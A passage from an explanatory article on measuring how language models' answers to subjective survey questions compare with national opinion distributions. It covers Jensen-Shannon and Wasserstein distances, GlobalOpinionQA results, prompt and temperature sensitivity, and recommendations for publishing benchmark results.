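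The third row shows how to game a distance score. A model that gives the same mixture of answers for every country doesn't distinguish X from Y, yet its distance is smaller than that of the model that identifies both countries' most common answers. A benchmark builder can catch this by also comparing the model's answers for X with its answers for Y. The two populations are 0.45 apart, while the single-mixture model's answers for them are 0 apart.

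Small panels limit how low the measured distance can be. Even a model that matched X perfectly would be about 0.1 from the answers of 30 random people in X, and about 0.05 from those of 100. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) used 100 human labels per item for such comparisons, which seems a sensible minimum. With a panel of 30, a difference of a few hundredths between models is meaningless on a single item, but it can be meaningful as an average over many items.

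### GlobalOpinionQA and its similarity measure

The best-known use of a distance is in GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built from 2,556 survey questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave each option and compared it with the share of people in each country who chose it:

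similarity = average over the questions of (1 − JS distance)

JS stands for Jensen-Shannon. To calculate the distance, first take the midpoint m of the two distributions, then measure how far each is from it:

m(o) = ½ × (p(o) + q(o))

KL(p, m) = sum over the options of p(o) × log₂(p(o) ÷ m(o))

JS distance = √(½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m))

A model that always answers A, the majority answer in country X, has a JS distance of 0.41 and so a similarity of 0.59. A model that answers with country Y's distribution when the question is about X gets the same score. Their total variation distances are 0.30 and 0.45. The JS distance penalizes the first model more heavily than total variation does because that model never chooses options that some people in X choose.

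Models are often too certain when a question has several defensible answers. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Without a country in the prompt, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

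Naming the country made the model's answers more similar to the survey responses, but partly by exaggeration. About 31% of Russians in the survey called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42% called it acceptable. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave 74% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". A separate answer key for each culture would mark the model wrong, because "acceptable" was the more common view, but it wouldn't show the exaggeration.

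*CAReDiO* scored the Pew part of GlobalOpinionQA by whether the model picked each country's most popular answer. With no role in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 46.3%, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 53.3%. When both were prompted to answer as someone from the culture, GPT-5 scored higher, at 60.1% to 55.8%. Its score without a role is weak evidence of its knowledge about a country, since that prompt may not have led it to answer for that country.

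If the options form a scale, neither TV nor JS is suitable, because both ignore the order. Suppose A to D ran from "always acceptable" to "never acceptable", with X's shares unchanged. Always answering C and always answering D would both give a TV of 0.95, although C is closer to what most people think. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps the answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 1.65 steps for C and 2.55 for D. Dividing by the longest possible distance, N − 1 steps for N options, and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment of 0.45 for C and 0.15 for D. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the JS distance for the rest, which is a good default for a benchmark with both.

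### Whether a model should imitate disagreement

A model may not need to match a distribution of answers at all. If guests ask for advice before a dinner in a country where most people finish their food, a model that tells one guest in five to leave some is no more helpful than one that always says to finish it. A better answer would be that most people finish their food, but leaving a little is fine. Neither share credit nor a distance between distributions can reward that answer, because the model has to pick one option.

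The scoring rule should depend on the purpose of the test. A separate answer key for each culture suits a test of whether a model knows the most common answer there. True-or-false judgments suit advice, where the model shouldn't recommend something rude or forbid something harmless. A measure of the distance between the model's answers and people's answers suits a model meant to stand in for survey respondents.

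A benchmark builder can test whether a model can estimate disagreement by asking, "Out of 100 people in X, how many would choose each option?" The reply is a full distribution, so the formulas above apply without treating random variation in the model's answers as variation among people. The model can then give the same sensible advice every time and still report that 20% of people disagree.

For open-ended answers, *CultureForest* uses a small model to classify whether a reply satisfies, violates or is neutral towards each norm behind the question. Satisfying a strict norm adds 1 point, violating it subtracts 1 and avoiding the issue subtracts 0.5. Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much. Because the penalties are somewhat arbitrary, the study tested 25 combinations of the two penalties and found that the rankings of models and countries barely changed. Benchmark builders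 who invent their own weights should run the same check.

### When the prompt matters more than the country

All these scores depend on how the builder obtains a model's answers, but none of them accounts for it. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they choose less likely answers. If a model's internal probabilities match X exactly, at 70, 20, 5 and 5%, it would be at distance 0 from X at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it would answer A 92% of the time and be at distance 0.22, and at 0 it would always answer A and be at distance 0.30. A comparison between two models is therefore unfair if they ran at different temperatures, and a distance calculated from a single answer at temperature 0 mostly reflects the setting.

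The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They kept the temperature at 0 and varied only the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation across the 15 countries. With equally many answers in each format, their formula gives half the difference between the two formats' average answers, so the real shifts were probably larger.

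In another experiment, the models rated job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The largest effect of any change tested came from asking for a reason before the rating, which shifted the preference between long-term and short-term attitudes. Rating two letters together rather than separately usually had a much smaller effect.

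The answer options can also create a preference. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they used a four-point scale without a midpoint, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Their conclusion about steering models towards a country is less well supported. With a standard prompt, the distance between models and people was about six times the distance between people from different countries, and an optimised prompt reduced this to about twice. But the data for each country are averages over many respondents, while each model gave individual answers. Averages tend to lie close together near the middle of a scale, so a single person from Brazil would probably be far from Brazil's average too. The models tested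 are also old now. The findings about wording don't depend on that comparison, and a developer can repeat the wording tests on any new model in an afternoon.

### What to publish

The most important step is to keep value-dependent items out of the main score. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) points out that overall accuracy on cultural benchmarks mixes culture-specific difficulty with ordinary gaps in knowledge. The same happens when a reasoning benchmark contains contested items. Models 1 and 2 from the earlier example, with 920 settled items and 80 contested ones, were 5.6 points apart on a single key. A fuller report could look like this, with invented figures for the people and the prompts:

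| | Model 1 | Model 2 | A typical person from that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 920 settled items | 85% | 85% | not measured |
| Matches X's majority on 80 contested items | 90% | 20% | 70% |
| Lowest and highest over eight prompts | 83% to 94% | 11% to 34% | |
| Matches Y's majority on the same items | 10% | 80% | 65% |
| Lowest and highest over eight prompts | 5% to 16% | 62% to 87% | |

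The first row shows that the two models reason equally well, and the rest show whose answers they give when the question names no country. The last column shows that Model 1 matches X's majority more often than a typical person from X does, which means it is more conventional than people there, not better informed. For share credit, the corresponding human figure is the chance that two people agree, which was 0.535 for Mara's dinner.

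Results for each culture should come with their own margins of error. On the true-or-false version of *CultureForest*, GPT-5.2 scored 46 points higher for its best country than for its worst. With about 100 questions per country, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 20 points between the highest and lowest of 53 countries, so a ranking of countries by score would be partly noise. An average over cultures can also hide the fact that a model does well in 40 countries and badly in 13. Topics need separate results too, since Khan and colleagues found that grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions gave almost no indication of how they would group on all six.

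The builder should publish the number of human respondents per item and culture, how they were recruited, the exact question they answered and the votes for every option. If the panel is younger or more urban than the country, weighting the responses can bring the vote shares closer to the population's. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, uses the weights supplied by the surveys.

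For each model, the report should state the temperature, whether the model reasoned before answering, and the full text of each prompt. Eight prompts are enough for a first check, combining two orders of the options, two wordings of the question, and two reply formats (the letter or the full answer). The simplest summary is the lowest and highest score across the prompts. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) offers a finer one, the average distance between a model's answer distributions and the single distribution closest to all of them. If two models' ranges overlap, the builder should compare them prompt by prompt before reporting that one is ahead.

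With this many rules and prompts, a builder could find a combination that favours almost any model. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the method before running the test, as social scientists often do, and having others try to overturn the result. Others can do this if the builder publishes the individual votes and model answers, which let them recalculate the scores under a different rule.
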